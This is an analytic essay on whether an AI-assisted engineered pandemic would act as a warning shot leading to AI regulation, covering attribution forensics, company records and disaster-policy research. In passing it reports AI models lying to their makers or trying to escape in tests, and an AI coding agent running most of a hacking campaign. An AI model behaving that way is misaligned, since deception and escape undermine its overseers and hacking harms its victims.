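This is probably because nobody could dispute what had happened in 2014 or whose laboratories were at fault, whereas the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. If so, Soares's test case shows how governments respond to a warning whose cause is uncertain, and an engineered pandemic with a proven origin might provoke a much faster reaction. The 2014 pause also went beyond the accidents, none of which involved genetic manipulation. Experts had been arguing about genetic manipulation experiments since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets, and the accidents gave the critics their chance. Advocates of AI rules hope an outbreak would give them roughly the same opportunity.

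Still, the pause ended in 2017, and The New Atlantis found no sign that the review system that followed had rejected any proposal outright. Neither the pause nor the new system covered the American-funded coronavirus studies, conducted partly in Wuhan, that later became notorious.

The government could also act quickly in 2014, and again in 2025, because it was paying for the research. It cannot use funding to control frontier AI in the same way, because private companies build it with investors' money. To restrict those companies, it would need a new law or an aggressive reading of an existing one, and the 2026 policy shows that gain-of-function research is still far from being restricted that way. Soares's case on premise 4 has therefore grown stronger.

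The same policy treats the two fields differently. It prohibits the dangerous experiments but exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. The rules do cover laboratory work based on such a design. On AI, the White House will convene a group to "monitor advancements". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes the contrast and adds that biotechnology is among the priorities of the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Officials had less reason to act on AI than on laboratories, because no AI-assisted outbreak had happened, but they considered AI in a document about preventing catastrophe and chose only to monitor it.

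### Eight tests for a warning shot

Soares argued from a precedent. The 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum that calls for a halt to advancing general AI capabilities instead breaks the path from disaster to regulation into eight tests. It was written to persuade people not to wait for a warning shot, so it may be biased towards finding that events fail the tests. The table lists each test with a judgement on whether an engineered pandemic would pass it. Some of these judgements differ from the essay's.

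| Test | What has to be true | An engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible, though forecasters think it improbable in any one year |
| Timely | It comes while governments can still prevent something worse | Depends on how fast AI advances |
| Visceral | People feel the harm | Passes |
| Sudden | There is a recognisable moment of shock | The disease may spread slowly; news of its origin could be sudden |
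| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people had thought plausible | Partly |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful |
| Response available | A credible proposal exists, with well-placed advocates | Better for narrow rules than for a halt |

The essay says a pandemic obviously counts as visceral, sudden and unexpected. It is hard to dispute that a pandemic is visceral, and an announcement that it was engineered could come suddenly even if the disease spread slowly.

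An engineered pandemic is less certain to surprise people than the essay suggests. The essay rates cyberattacks as less surprising because people have warned about them for years and seen them in films. The same reasoning applies to a pandemic, since AI companies have warned about AI-assisted biological attacks and everyone over the age of about ten has lived through a pandemic. Proof that somebody built the pathogen, or that an ordinary chatbot had been enough help, could still shock people, but that shock might work only once. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore argues that when the first event is confusing, people worry less about the next one because they feel they have heard it all before.

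The essay raises three doubts about whether an engineered pandemic would lead to AI regulation. The first is timing, because governments might be too busy with the disease to deal with AI before it was too late. The second is attribution, since investigators may never establish whether AI played a part. The third is backlash, because AI would also be part of the response to the pandemic. The essay does not analyze whether a policy response would be available, as this depends much more on what advocates have prepared than on the event.

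Requiring an event to pass eight tests makes success look unlikely, but the tests are not independent. If they were, a pandemic with an 80% chance of passing each one would pass all eight only about 17% of the time. Clear evidence that a company had ignored warnings and helped an attacker would raise the odds of passing the tests for attribution, surprise and backlash together. Not every test is strictly necessary, either, and the essay itself acknowledges that a society might recognize the danger without a sudden event.

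The tests also use a very demanding standard of success. The essay's goal is to end the race towards superhuman AI, which probably does require people to turn against the technology. A law on synthesis screening would need no such backlash. Managed access to biodesign tools would need some agreement that AI had contributed to the pandemic, and mandatory testing would need rather more. A pandemic that failed as a warning shot by the essay's standard could still produce several of these milder rules.

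### AI as the cure

Backlash is the only one of the eight tests that could reverse the forecast. If the public came to see AI as the way out of the pandemic, the outbreak would speed AI up.

Even if investigators proved that a chatbot had helped the attackers, the country would still urgently need vaccines, drugs and tests. AI companies would offer their models to the laboratories working on these, and some of the offers would be useful, as AI is already good at predicting the shapes of proteins. A politician who proposed restricting those companies during the emergency would be accused of delaying a cure. The companies could also argue that defenders need to stay ahead because attackers will keep getting better tools, including models that anyone can download and nobody can recall. Slowing AI development at home would also look like surrender if the attackers came from a hostile state.

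This argument doesn't require the companies to be cynical. They could believe it, and it could even be true.

Anthropic has already cited an attack that used its AI as a reason to keep developing it. In 2025 the company partly disrupted a hacking campaign in which its own coding agent had carried out most of the operation. Anthropic then asked why it should keep developing such models, and answered that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it crucial for defence. A pandemic would be far deadlier than a hacking campaign, but an AI company could give almost the same answer after one.

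Yudkowsky and Soares, who imagine AI companies responding to a bioweapon in this way, base their expectation on a more basic argument. They think a superintelligent AI that turned on people would leave nobody able to pass laws, so any disaster that people survive and learn from must involve a much weaker system, and probably a human criminal. People would then have little reason to connect it with superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people once predicted the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape, and that when AIs did so in tests, the response was "a collective shrug". Their argument matters less to someone who worries mainly about bioweapons, since that person sees the misuse of weak models as the danger.

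There are signs that governments would favour biodefence over AI regulation. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported in August 2026 that growing fears of AI-enabled attacks had led the administration to revive biosecurity efforts, years after it cut the departments responsible. According to Nextgov, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 that asked lawmakers to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, on the grounds that AI may erode the barriers that kept biological weapons out of reach. The request is sensible, and screening would probably do more to prevent an attack than many rules on AI would, but it would place the legal duty on DNA suppliers rather than AI companies.

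The AI industry has political allies that virologists never had. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how American officials showed interest in clamping down on AI risks in the spring of 2026, after companies warned that a new Anthropic model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and how figures aligned with Silicon Valley then pushed back. In a pandemic, those figures would have a better argument than they had in June, because they could say that lives depended on AI.

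### When that argument would fail

Virologists made the same argument for years, saying that scientists had to create dangerous viruses to learn which ones threatened people and to prepare vaccines and surveillance. COVID-19 should have strengthened their case by making the threat of pandemics undeniable, but it made the risk of their own work easier to imagine. Two of the field's most prominent defenders, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, conceded in August 2020 that their opponents had been right about how vulnerable the world was. Six years later the government withdrew its money. So the argument that we need a dangerous technology to protect us from the danger can fail to persuade, even after a disaster that seems to support it.

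Gain-of-function research lost partly because its benefits were hard to see. *If Anyone Builds It* calls them negligible and the microbiologists' society disagrees, but no virologist could point to a famous vaccine that the research had produced. How AI companies fared would depend on whether they could show a clearer benefit. If a vaccine arrived quickly and its makers credited AI, the companies would be heroes. But people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine, and a better model cannot make volunteers develop immunity any faster. An AI-designed vaccine that reached the public after two years of deaths would do little to redeem the company whose chatbot had helped to cause them. The essay with the eight tests includes a related concession about cyberattacks, that a society suffering repeated harm may stop believing AI can defend it.

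The argument also has a logical gap, because AI could be essential to vaccine research without companies needing to be free to build and release ever more capable general-purpose models. A government could give approved laboratories all the AI they wanted and still require a licence for the next frontier model, or block public access to its most dangerous biological functions. The 2026 policy on pathogens makes a similar distinction. It forbids federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research but expressly allows work on medical countermeasures, with a fast review for projects needed in a public health emergency. Officials made this distinction despite protests that the two kinds of work overlap. A similar distinction for AI would be hard to make if the best tool for designing vaccines were the newest general-purpose model, and much easier if it were a specialised biodesign tool. The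 companies' case therefore becomes stronger as general-purpose models take over more of this work.

The defence would sound much worse from a company that had clearly been reckless. Governments could then buy AI help from that company's rivals while punishing the company itself. That would satisfy public anger but leave the industry as a whole free to speed up.

### A government too busy to act

A very severe pandemic could also prevent regulation by exhausting the people who would have to write it. The essay with the eight tests argues that the disease might burden society so heavily that governments would lose their last chance to control AI, while AI development continued at nearly its usual pace.

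In the field that Soares chose, COVID-19 delayed an effort to make pandemics less likely. In January 2020 the US health department asked its biosecurity advisory board to review the rules on risky pathogen research. According to The New Atlantis, the pandemic interrupted the review at once, as the board turned to the emergency, and the department did not renew its request until almost exactly two years later. The board reported in March 2023.

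AI changes a lot in two years, as it showed by matching virologists at troubleshooting sooner than expected. If a review of AI rules stalled for as long as the pathogen review did, its proposals would be written for systems that nobody used any more by the time it resumed.

An outbreak bad enough to paralyse a government would probably also disrupt AI companies. Their researchers can work from home, but making chips, building data centres and keeping the power on require workers on site. The companies could still train models on the computers they already had, so AI development would probably slow down less than government would.

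A government busy with an emergency can still make law, as the COVID-19 laws of 2020 showed. Congress left prevention out of those laws because it had other priorities. A short clause on AI could pass as part of an emergency bill if somebody had already drafted it and the leadership didn't object. A licensing system for frontier AI would be much harder to pass this way because it needs a regulator, staff and agreed technical standards, and the officials best able to set these up would include many of those working on the outbreak.

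The attention might also return later. Anger about the origin of COVID-19 affected American policy more in 2025 and 2026 than in 2020. Someone who wants laboratories and DNA suppliers better controlled could tolerate a delay of that length. But Soares fears that AI may escape human control within a few years, and a ban that arrives six years after the disaster could easily be too late to prevent that.

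## Would the outbreak be traced to AI?

Pinning a pandemic on AI would take four findings, and each is hard to reach without the ones before it:

1. Somebody engineered the pathogen.
2. A particular person, group or state released it, on purpose or by accident.
3. That culprit used AI, and the AI made a real difference.
4. Legislators and the public accept all of this.

Geneticists can start investigating whether the pathogen was engineered as soon as they have samples. Identifying a culprit requires detectives, epidemiologists and spies, and showing what AI contributed requires chat logs or seized computers. Past investigations suggest that this work could take many years. In a Munich exercise about a fictional AI-engineered pandemic, leaders had the answer in about four weeks, but only because it was written into the scenario.

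### Signs of engineering

People who alter an organism often leave traces in its DNA. These range from an obvious foreign gene to a few changed letters of genetic code, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025). Older detection methods were slow and costly and caught only some kinds of change, according to IARPA's *FELIX*. IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, set up the six-year FELIX programme (Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators) to develop better methods.

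Berkeley Lab's *Natural or Not* (2023) describes how the laboratory tested these tools. Scientists there and at two partner institutions made nearly 200 sample organisms with harmless modifications, some as small as a single genetic letter, and mixed in unmodified organisms as controls. IARPA wanted tools that would catch at least 90% of the engineered organisms while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of the natural ones. A combination of several computer models met the target for false alarms but caught only about 72% of the engineered organisms. Single models caught 55% to 70%.

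How much such a test proves depends on how likely engineering seemed beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 new outbreaks is engineered. Out of 10,000 outbreaks, the combined models would flag 72 of the 100 engineered ones and 99 of the 9,900 natural ones, so a flagged outbreak would probably be natural. If other evidence had already put the probability of engineering at 50%, a positive result would raise it to almost 99%, while a negative result would lower it only to 22%.

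Scientists would probably do better than this in a real pandemic. FELIX was meant for quick screening, and its last round of tests included soil and the gut contents of a cow. A pandemic pathogen would get months of attention from the world's best laboratories. The software has also improved. *Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* (Adler, Bader and colleagues, 2024) reports a blind test of a system called GUARDIAN, which found inserted sequences in 13 kinds of organism, with few false alarms and no need for an expert to check the results. But inserted sequences are already the changes that existing tools detect best, and the Bulletin warns that some ways of altering a pathogen leave no detectable trace.

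The United States has been slow to turn this research into a working service. DiEuliis and Giordano (2022), in *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World*, complained that the government had not designated any standard forensic tool for detecting engineered strains in a pandemic. In an August 2026 Harvard report, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues were still asking Congress to fund FELIX's conversion into a "standing operational capability". They also recommend a national library of the engineering signatures of laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, and more tools that can recognise an agent designed mostly by AI. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded from a workshop that the technologies for biodefence are "now largely available" but that nobody has combined them into one system. On that view the obstacle is more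 organisational than scientific, and a government could remove it before an outbreak.

### Finding the culprit

Genetic analysis can also narrow the search for a culprit. Engineers' habitual choices leave what *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* calls a "methodological signature". Software that looked for these signatures identified the right laboratory 48% of the time in 2018 and 70% by 2020.

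That year a public contest improved on it again. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes how nearly 300 teams tried to match plasmids, small loops of DNA common in genetic engineering, to the laboratories that had made them, with 1,314 possible answers. The best team's first guess was right 81.9% of the time, and a combination of the winning models reached 83.1%.

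A first guess that is wrong one time in six is little use to a prosecutor. The combined model's shortlist had to include 177 laboratories to have a 99% chance of containing the right one. That would still help detectives, who could set aside more than a thousand others, but it would not be enough to charge anyone. The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. It was off by an average of 23.5 percentage points for three of the four prizewinners, so a stated confidence of 90% would carry little weight in court.

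The contest was also far easier than a real case, because its plasmids came from a public repository to which laboratories send their work voluntarily. The Bulletin notes that laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens are absent from such repositories, and a secret weapons programme certainly would be. One way round this is to guess the country instead of the laboratory, which a 2020 study at MIT did correctly more than 75% of the time across 33 countries. A culprit could also plant somebody else's genetic signature. The Bulletin concludes that genetic evidence alone is unlikely to identify a perpetrator for certain, and that investigators will also need intelligence and a record of where the disease first appeared.

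The anthrax letters of 2001 show how long it can take to trace an attack, even with plenty of physical evidence. Somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators, and five people died. The FBI had the envelopes, the postmarks and the spores. It spent years investigating one scientist, whom the government later cleared, and then concluded that another was responsible, but he died in 2008 before any trial. It closed the case in 2010. Investigators of a pandemic might have much less evidence, because there would be no letters to examine, and the first patients may have recovered or died before anyone thinks to ask where they had been.

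The search for COVID-19's origin has taken almost as long and has produced no agreed answer. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes the debate as of July 2026. The earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan, and a 2024 study found traces of the virus and of animals that can catch it in the same part of that market. But nobody has found an infected animal there, and the Chinese government has not released all its data. After three years of work, an advisory group of 27 scientists at the World Health Organization (WHO) judged in June 2025 that a jump from animals was the best-supported explanation, but called the origin inconclusive until more information arrives. Most virologists who study the question are more confident of an animal origin than the group was. Some American intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory accident, with low to moderate confidence.

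COVID-19 is a slightly pessimistic comparison, because the main dispute is about how the virus reached people. The WHO group found no scientific evidence that it had been deliberately manipulated in a laboratory (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2025). Clear proof that a pathogen was engineered would rule out an origin like the Wuhan market, and investigators could then focus on laboratories. But the search could still stall, as it did for COVID-19, if the laboratory were in a country that refused to open its records. A government whose own scientists had released the pathogen would have a strong reason to refuse.

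### What company records could show

An ordinary DNA sequence contains no record of whether a model designed it. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tests a way to add one. The method adjusts how two DNA-writing models choose each piece of a sequence, so that the output carries a faint statistical pattern that anyone with the right key can check for. The detector found the pattern in all 3,088 marked sequences from each model and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of unmarked ones. It still worked almost perfectly after random changes at up to 2% of positions.

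This is promising, but only for a developer who runs the model on its own servers and chooses to add the watermark. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without the watermark. Provatas and colleagues also did not test the method against someone trying to remove the mark, or check that marked DNA still works in a living cell. A watermark in DNA could never show that a chatbot had given someone advice.

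Investigators would therefore depend mostly on records of what the culprit typed. An AI company might have them, but under the current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, an old conversation would probably survive only if the company had classified it as dangerous. But a system that recognised the danger would probably also have blocked the help. So the conversations that mattered most would be the ones that looked innocent, and those are the most likely to have been deleted by the time investigators asked for them, perhaps two years later.

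Companies might not want to search their records, either. Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for risky research, but it had caught those cases, so disclosing them made its safeguards look good. A company that found its chatbot had helped kill a million people would be producing evidence for lawsuits against it. A court could order a search if investigators knew which company to name. But a company that hid such records would be in far worse trouble if it were found out, and its employees might reveal them.

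If the model was open-source, investigators may have no company to ask for usage records. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) notes that people can download open-source models, modify them and run them without company oversight. The only record of such use is on the user's machine.

The attacker's own computer may be the best evidence. If police arrest a lone attacker, they will probably seize a laptop and a phone, which may still hold whatever the attacker asked an AI. If intelligence agencies blame a foreign state, no one will seize its computers. AI's role would therefore be easiest to prove if the attacker was an amateur working alone, and hardest if it was a government.

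Even a complete set of chats would not settle whether AI made a difference, because it would show that the culprit used the chatbot but not that they needed it. Defenders of the company could say that the chatbot only repeated what a culprit with a doctorate in virology already knew, though that defence would fail if the culprit had no laboratory experience. Experts already disagree about how much AI helps novices in controlled trials, and they would disagree more with billions of dollars in damages at stake. The public may not care much whether the culprit needed the help, and one chat in which a model readily answers a murderer's question would probably influence public opinion more than any expert's estimate.

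### A worked example

The table uses invented numbers to show how quickly these doubts compound. It assumes that somebody did engineer a pandemic with AI's help, and gives the chance that all four findings would be established within two years. The chance for each finding assumes that those above it have already been established.

| Finding | Invented chance | Chance of all four if this one were certain |
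|---|---|---|
| Somebody engineered the pathogen | 70% | 7% |
| A particular culprit released it | 40% | 13% |
| The culprit's use of AI made a difference | 30% | 17% |
| Legislators and the public accept this | 60% | 8% |

Multiplying the four chances gives 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 5%. None of the four is especially pessimistic, but together they imply that AI would not be blamed for about 19 in 20 outbreaks it had helped to cause.

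With these figures, proving AI's part matters most. If that proof were certain, the overall chance would more than triple, whereas perfect genetic forensics would add only two percentage points. Better record-keeping by AI companies would therefore help attribution more than a better FELIX would. But this ranking depends on the guesses. Someone who put the chance of finding the culprit at 20%, and the chance of then proving AI's part at 60%, would get the same overall chance but should spend the money on detective work.

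The findings also affect one another. If the culprit were an amateur caught with a laptop, the chance of proving AI's part might be 80% instead of 30%, which would raise the total to about 13%. The findings can come in a different order too. Once scientists publish the pathogen's genome, an AI company could search its records for users who had asked about something similar, which might lead police to the culprit.

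### Suspicion without proof

Politicians often act without waiting for proof, although the calculations above assume that they wait. The still unproven belief that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory did much to bring about the American ban on funding the riskiest pathogen research. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) calls a leak the "true origins" of the disease.

In June 2026 the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, went further and accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the national institute for infectious diseases, of paying for the research that started the pandemic. It made the accusation in a press release, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* (ODNI). DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, reviewed the documents released with it. They confirm that American money had reached coronavirus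 research involving the Wuhan laboratory, which was already public knowledge. They contain no intelligence assessment that this research caused the pandemic, and they identify no American-funded virus that became the one behind COVID-19. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* is much more sympathetic to the idea of a leak, but it also says that the press release "went further than what the documents themselves appear to show".

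There is a respectable case for acting on suspicion. DiEuliis and Giordano argued in 2022 that the mere possibility of a laboratory leak was reason enough to re-examine the rules for laboratories, even if the virus had come from an animal. After an outbreak of uncertain origin, a legislator could likewise argue for re-examining the rules for AI because a chatbot could have helped, even if nobody can show that one did. That is a sound argument for testing models but a weaker one for stopping their development, because such a large sacrifice calls for better evidence.

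In the worked example, there is a 92% chance that investigators fail to prove AI's part within two years. If legislators and the public come to blame AI anyway in 15% of those cases, that adds about 14 percentage points to the original 5, for a total chance of about 19% that AI takes the blame. Most of that chance would come from suspicion without proof, so forensic proof may matter less to the politics than the people who work on it hope.

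But suspicion leads to some kinds of rule more easily than others. One party could restrict pathogen research on its own, through conditions on federal money. A law to license frontier AI would usually need votes from people who don't share the suspicion. In 2002, Congress did tighten the rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens, eight years before the FBI closed its case on the anthrax letters. The September 11 attacks were a large part of the reason, but legislators could also act without knowing who sent the letters because nobody doubted that they were an attack.

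Suspicion also tends to fall on whoever people already distrust, which includes big technology companies but also laboratories and their funders. Earlier in June 2026 Gabbard's office had announced a secret network of 120 American-funded laboratories around the world, 40 of them in Ukraine. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, described the claim as an echo of Russian disinformation, and DiResta says that much of the work was already public and was meant to reduce biological threats. So American officials who recently went beyond the evidence about biological danger accused laboratories and the people who fund them. After a real outbreak, a president who was friendly to the AI industry could easily do the same, or blame a foreign rival. Wrongly blaming a rival could be much more dangerous than a bad AI law, because it could lead to war, as claims about weapons that did not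 exist did in Iraq.

### How the three outbreaks differ

If the culprits had used a biodesign tool, scientists would have the best chance of noticing that the pathogen was engineered, since a new design might look unlike anything in nature. It would also be easy to argue that AI had made a difference if human experts could not have produced the design themselves. But most of these tools are open source, so there may be no company with records. Without a watermark, the case for AI's involvement would rest on experts saying that no person could have made the design. Some experts would disagree, and the public would have to decide whom to believe, much as it has with the origin of COVID-19.

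A chatbot's role in an outbreak would be harder to prove, but proof would provoke a stronger public reaction. Nothing in the genome would point to AI, so investigators would have to find the culprit or the chats. The chats would be in plain language, with a famous company's name on them, and a newspaper could print them. Anyone who expects a pandemic to lead to strict rules on frontier AI is mostly relying on a chatbot-assisted outbreak, and on an attacker careless enough to leave the evidence behind.

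If people had engineered the outbreak without AI, a thorough investigation should clear the AI companies, but it might not. Investigators would almost certainly find that somebody in the laboratory had used a chatbot, even if only to edit a grant application, and a politician who wanted AI rules could use that to argue for them. A company could report that it had searched its records and found nothing, but it could not prove that nobody had used a downloaded model instead.

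## Do disasters change policy? The statistical evidence

Even if the public blamed AI for an outbreak, new laws might not follow. The famous disasters usually cited as evidence that they would are a biased sample. A disaster often becomes famous because something changed afterwards, and few people remember the floods and droughts that changed nothing. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing which disasters to study before checking whether policy changed.

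Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) measured policy change in 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. Under the Hyogo Framework, a United Nations plan for reducing the harm from natural hazards, governments scored their own progress on 22 activities from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The researchers subtracted each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015, so a positive number meant policy had improved.

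They also measured how hard disasters had hit each country. A flood that would be exceptional in Canada might be ordinary in Bangladesh, so they compared each country with its own past, using records of 10,976 events between 1970 and 2011. They divided each country's average for 2007–2011 by its long-run average, separately for the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. A result of 2 meant those years had been twice as bad as usual on that measure.

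Countries that had suffered unusually badly did not improve their policies more than other countries did. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative on all four measures, even after controlling for national income, type of hazard and starting scores.

Yet 63 of the 85 countries, or 74%, did improve. Someone who picked a country that had just had a disaster would therefore have roughly a three in four chance of finding better policies a few years later, and could easily conclude that the government had learned from the disaster. But most countries where hazards had affected fewer people than usual also improved. Swaziland, which improved the most, by 1.55 points, was one of them.

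Chile and Japan show how much a single case can mislead. Both had economic losses several times their long-run average. Chile's score then rose by 0.85, the second-largest improvement, while Japan's did not change, even though the 2011 tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Nobody has yet explained why countries differ so much.

Governments scored themselves, some probably more strictly than others, and these inconsistencies could hide a modest effect of disasters. The scores also cover only preparation for natural hazards. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt points out that Fukushima did change Japan's energy policy, as the country set out to depend less on nuclear power. This exception is important here because limits on frontier AI after a pandemic would also restrict a technology that people blamed,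 so they would be more like Japan's turn against nuclear power than like better tsunami warnings.

### When policy does change

Switzerland's long records make it possible to compare many disasters within one country. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) identifies 13 major floods between 1848 and 2020 and concludes that three of them, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, helped change the basic aims of flood policy. Those three did the most economic damage, and deaths mattered much less. The 1910 flood killed 27 people but led only to minor adjustments, while the 1987 flood killed eight and led to a new law.

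Public attention did not explain the difference either. Of the three floods that changed policy, only the one in 2005 got much attention from newspapers and parliament. Apart from their cost, all three had in common that an organised group or a government agency already wanted the change. Before the 1868 flood, for instance, the Swiss Forestry Association had long warned that cutting down forests made floods worse, but officials took little notice until the flood came.

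The evidence is limited to three successes in one country, and a historian who knows which floods led to reform will more easily spot the reformers who were waiting. The national parliament may also have taken so little interest because flood control in Switzerland is mostly a job for the cantons. Still, Swiss policy could change without much public attention, but only when there were people ready to change it. This is a problem for the argument that a pandemic would bring strict rules by making voters care more about AI.

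Rosbach's *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy* describes an Oregon State University study of 15 extreme weather events between 2012 and 2017. American communities adopted policies for future disasters only after an event that killed many people or led the president to declare a disaster, and even then not always. Democratic-leaning communities also needed focused media coverage, while Republican-leaning ones acted if they had already been through other unusual weather.

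The changes were modest. Communities built levees, firebreaks and tornado shelters, but the researchers found none that responded by trying to cut carbon emissions. The study did not include places that had escaped extreme weather, so communities might have built some of the levees anyway.

This is probably the most useful of these findings for AI. A tornado shelter is a narrow response, like DNA synthesis screening after a pandemic, whereas a limit on frontier AI would be more like a cut in emissions, because it would address a suspected underlying cause. The comparison isn't exact, since a town can't do much about the climate by itself, while the US Congress could do a great deal about American AI companies.

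*Do natural hazard events and disasters trigger political and legislative change?* (Kirk, Ricart and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 studies of hazards that hit farming, forestry or fishing, mostly in rich countries, and found a similar pattern. Governments often reviewed their policies or moved responsibility between central and local authorities. They passed major new laws much less often, though Australia did so during its long Millennium Drought and Britain did after the 2007 floods. The review may understate how often laws changed, because many of the studies were mainly about something else, such as economic losses, and some were published too early to record later laws.

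Kirk and colleagues found no evidence that sudden disasters were more likely to change policy than slow ones. *The Political Impact of Environmental Disasters*, from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, argues instead that sudden, visible events provoke political reactions more easily. If Kirk and colleagues are right, a pandemic's slow spread would limit its effect on policy less than Birkland's definition of a focusing event suggests.

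### Why concern does not become law

Disasters do seem to worry people, which makes the lack of new policy puzzling. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters?*, cite evidence that Europeans who experience extreme weather become more concerned about the environment and more likely to vote Green. But mainstream parties do not talk about the environment more after such weather. Galanis and colleagues offer an economic model of this gap, in which a government decides how much to spend on preventing future climate disasters:

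1. A disaster strikes. Because it is so vivid, voters overestimate the danger of another one and want more prevention.
2. The disaster also destroys income and property. People have less to spare, and rebuilding competes with prevention for what is left.
3. The government wants to be re-elected, so it chooses the mix of spending that a typical swing voter would like best. Prevention rises if the extra fear outweighs the loss, and falls if it does not.
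4. Fear fades over time, but the country takes years to replace what it lost. Prevention can therefore stay lower than it would have been for as long as a decade.

In the simplest version of the model, a disaster changes spending on prevention by

(βακθψ − γδK₀) / (βα²κδK₁ + γ).

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends on the numerator. The numerator's first term is the effect of fear. It grows with the weight that voters give to the future (β), how well prevention works (α), how steeply the chance of disaster rises with the underlying risk (κ), how much voters overreact (θ) and how much one disaster adds to future risk (ψ). The second term is the effect of the loss. It multiplies the severity of the disaster (δ) by the country's capital stock when the disaster strikes (K₀) and by how sharply the value people place on extra income rises as they get poorer (γ). K₁ is the capital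 stock in the next period.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fear term is 2 and the loss term is 1 for every 10% of national output destroyed. A disaster that destroyed 10% of output would increase prevention, since 2 − 1 is positive, but one that destroyed 30% would reduce it, since 2 − 3 is negative. So the worst disasters could do the least for prevention, even though they alarm people most.

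That conclusion is partly built into the simple version of the model, because severity appears only in the loss term on top. In the fuller version, a worse disaster also makes it more valuable to prevent the next one. It is also hard to see why fear should directly make prevention seem more worthwhile. In the simple version, the chance of disaster rises linearly with risk, so a given amount of prevention removes the same amount of danger however frightened voters are. The verbal argument about fear is plausible, but the formula does not prove it.

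Galanis and colleagues illustrate the model with a run of storms that hit western Europe in early 1990. They compared four countries where the number of climate disasters that year was more than four standard deviations above normal (Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) with twelve neighbours. Over the next decade, the four passed about 0.3 fewer climate laws each than expected from the comparison. This is a large gap relative to the average country's total of only about 0.3 such laws in that period.

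The illustration is weak, as the researchers more or less admit. Finland counted as an extreme case because it had two disasters in one year and normally had almost none. When the researchers lowered the threshold to three standard deviations, which brought in more countries, the effect disappeared. When they looked at laws and policies together and tested 1991 or 1992 as the year of the storms, instead of 1990, they found almost the same gap, so something else may have caused it. The extra damage in the four countries was also only about 0.12% of GDP a year, which seems too little to stop a parliament from passing laws. Other research they cite found no significant link between climate disasters and laws to cut emissions. It is safer to conclude that disasters do little to bring about such laws than that they prevent them.

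A shortage of money probably wouldn't stop a government from regulating AI after a pandemic, since a licensing system costs very little compared with rebuilding a city. Galanis and colleagues also suggest that a disaster puts officials into a crisis mode that leaves them little time for long-term risks. This explanation fits a pandemic better, and it may help explain why the COVID-19 laws of 2020 did nothing to prevent the next pandemic.

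### From floods to an engineered pandemic

None of these studies isolates the effect of epidemics or technological accidents on policy. Nohrstedt and colleagues included epidemics but pooled them with storms, earthquakes and other hazards.

According to Galanis and colleagues, Birkland observed in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) that governments learn less reliably from natural disasters than from man-made ones. This makes sense because a legislature can regulate an oil company but not a hurricane. The Chernobyl accident, which was man-made, badly damaged public trust in advanced technology, according to the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory. An engineered pandemic would also be man-made, so the results for floods and storms probably understate the chance of new laws. For laws on AI, though, this holds only if people blame an AI company as well as the attacker.

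An engineered pandemic would also be new. Nohrstedt and colleagues measured whether floods were worse than usual for a country, but the countries had nearly always had floods before and had officials responsible for handling them. Their data therefore provide little evidence about a disaster that is the first of its kind. In the CNDS interview *When do disasters spark transformative policy change and why?*, Nohrstedt says that disasters which reveal a new or underestimated threat are likely to open a wide debate. That debate might not produce a law, however. Nohrstedt adds that a disaster has less effect when other urgent problems fill the agenda. A pandemic would itself create many such problems. Nohrstedt also says that public attention usually fades before officials do the work of reform.

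*The transformative potential of disasters* (Nohrstedt, 2022) suggests that policy can still change when new people join the debate or when decision-makers receive temporary powers. After an engineered pandemic, bereaved families could become a powerful lobby for AI rules. A government with emergency powers might also restrict a particular AI model within weeks, though the restriction could lapse when the emergency ended.

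The scale of a pandemic makes prediction harder still. The deadliest of the 13 Swiss floods killed 50 people, and a pattern among disasters of that size may not hold for one that kills millions. A pandemic would also reach almost every country, so even afterwards researchers would have no untouched countries as a control group and would have to compare harder-hit places with less affected ones.

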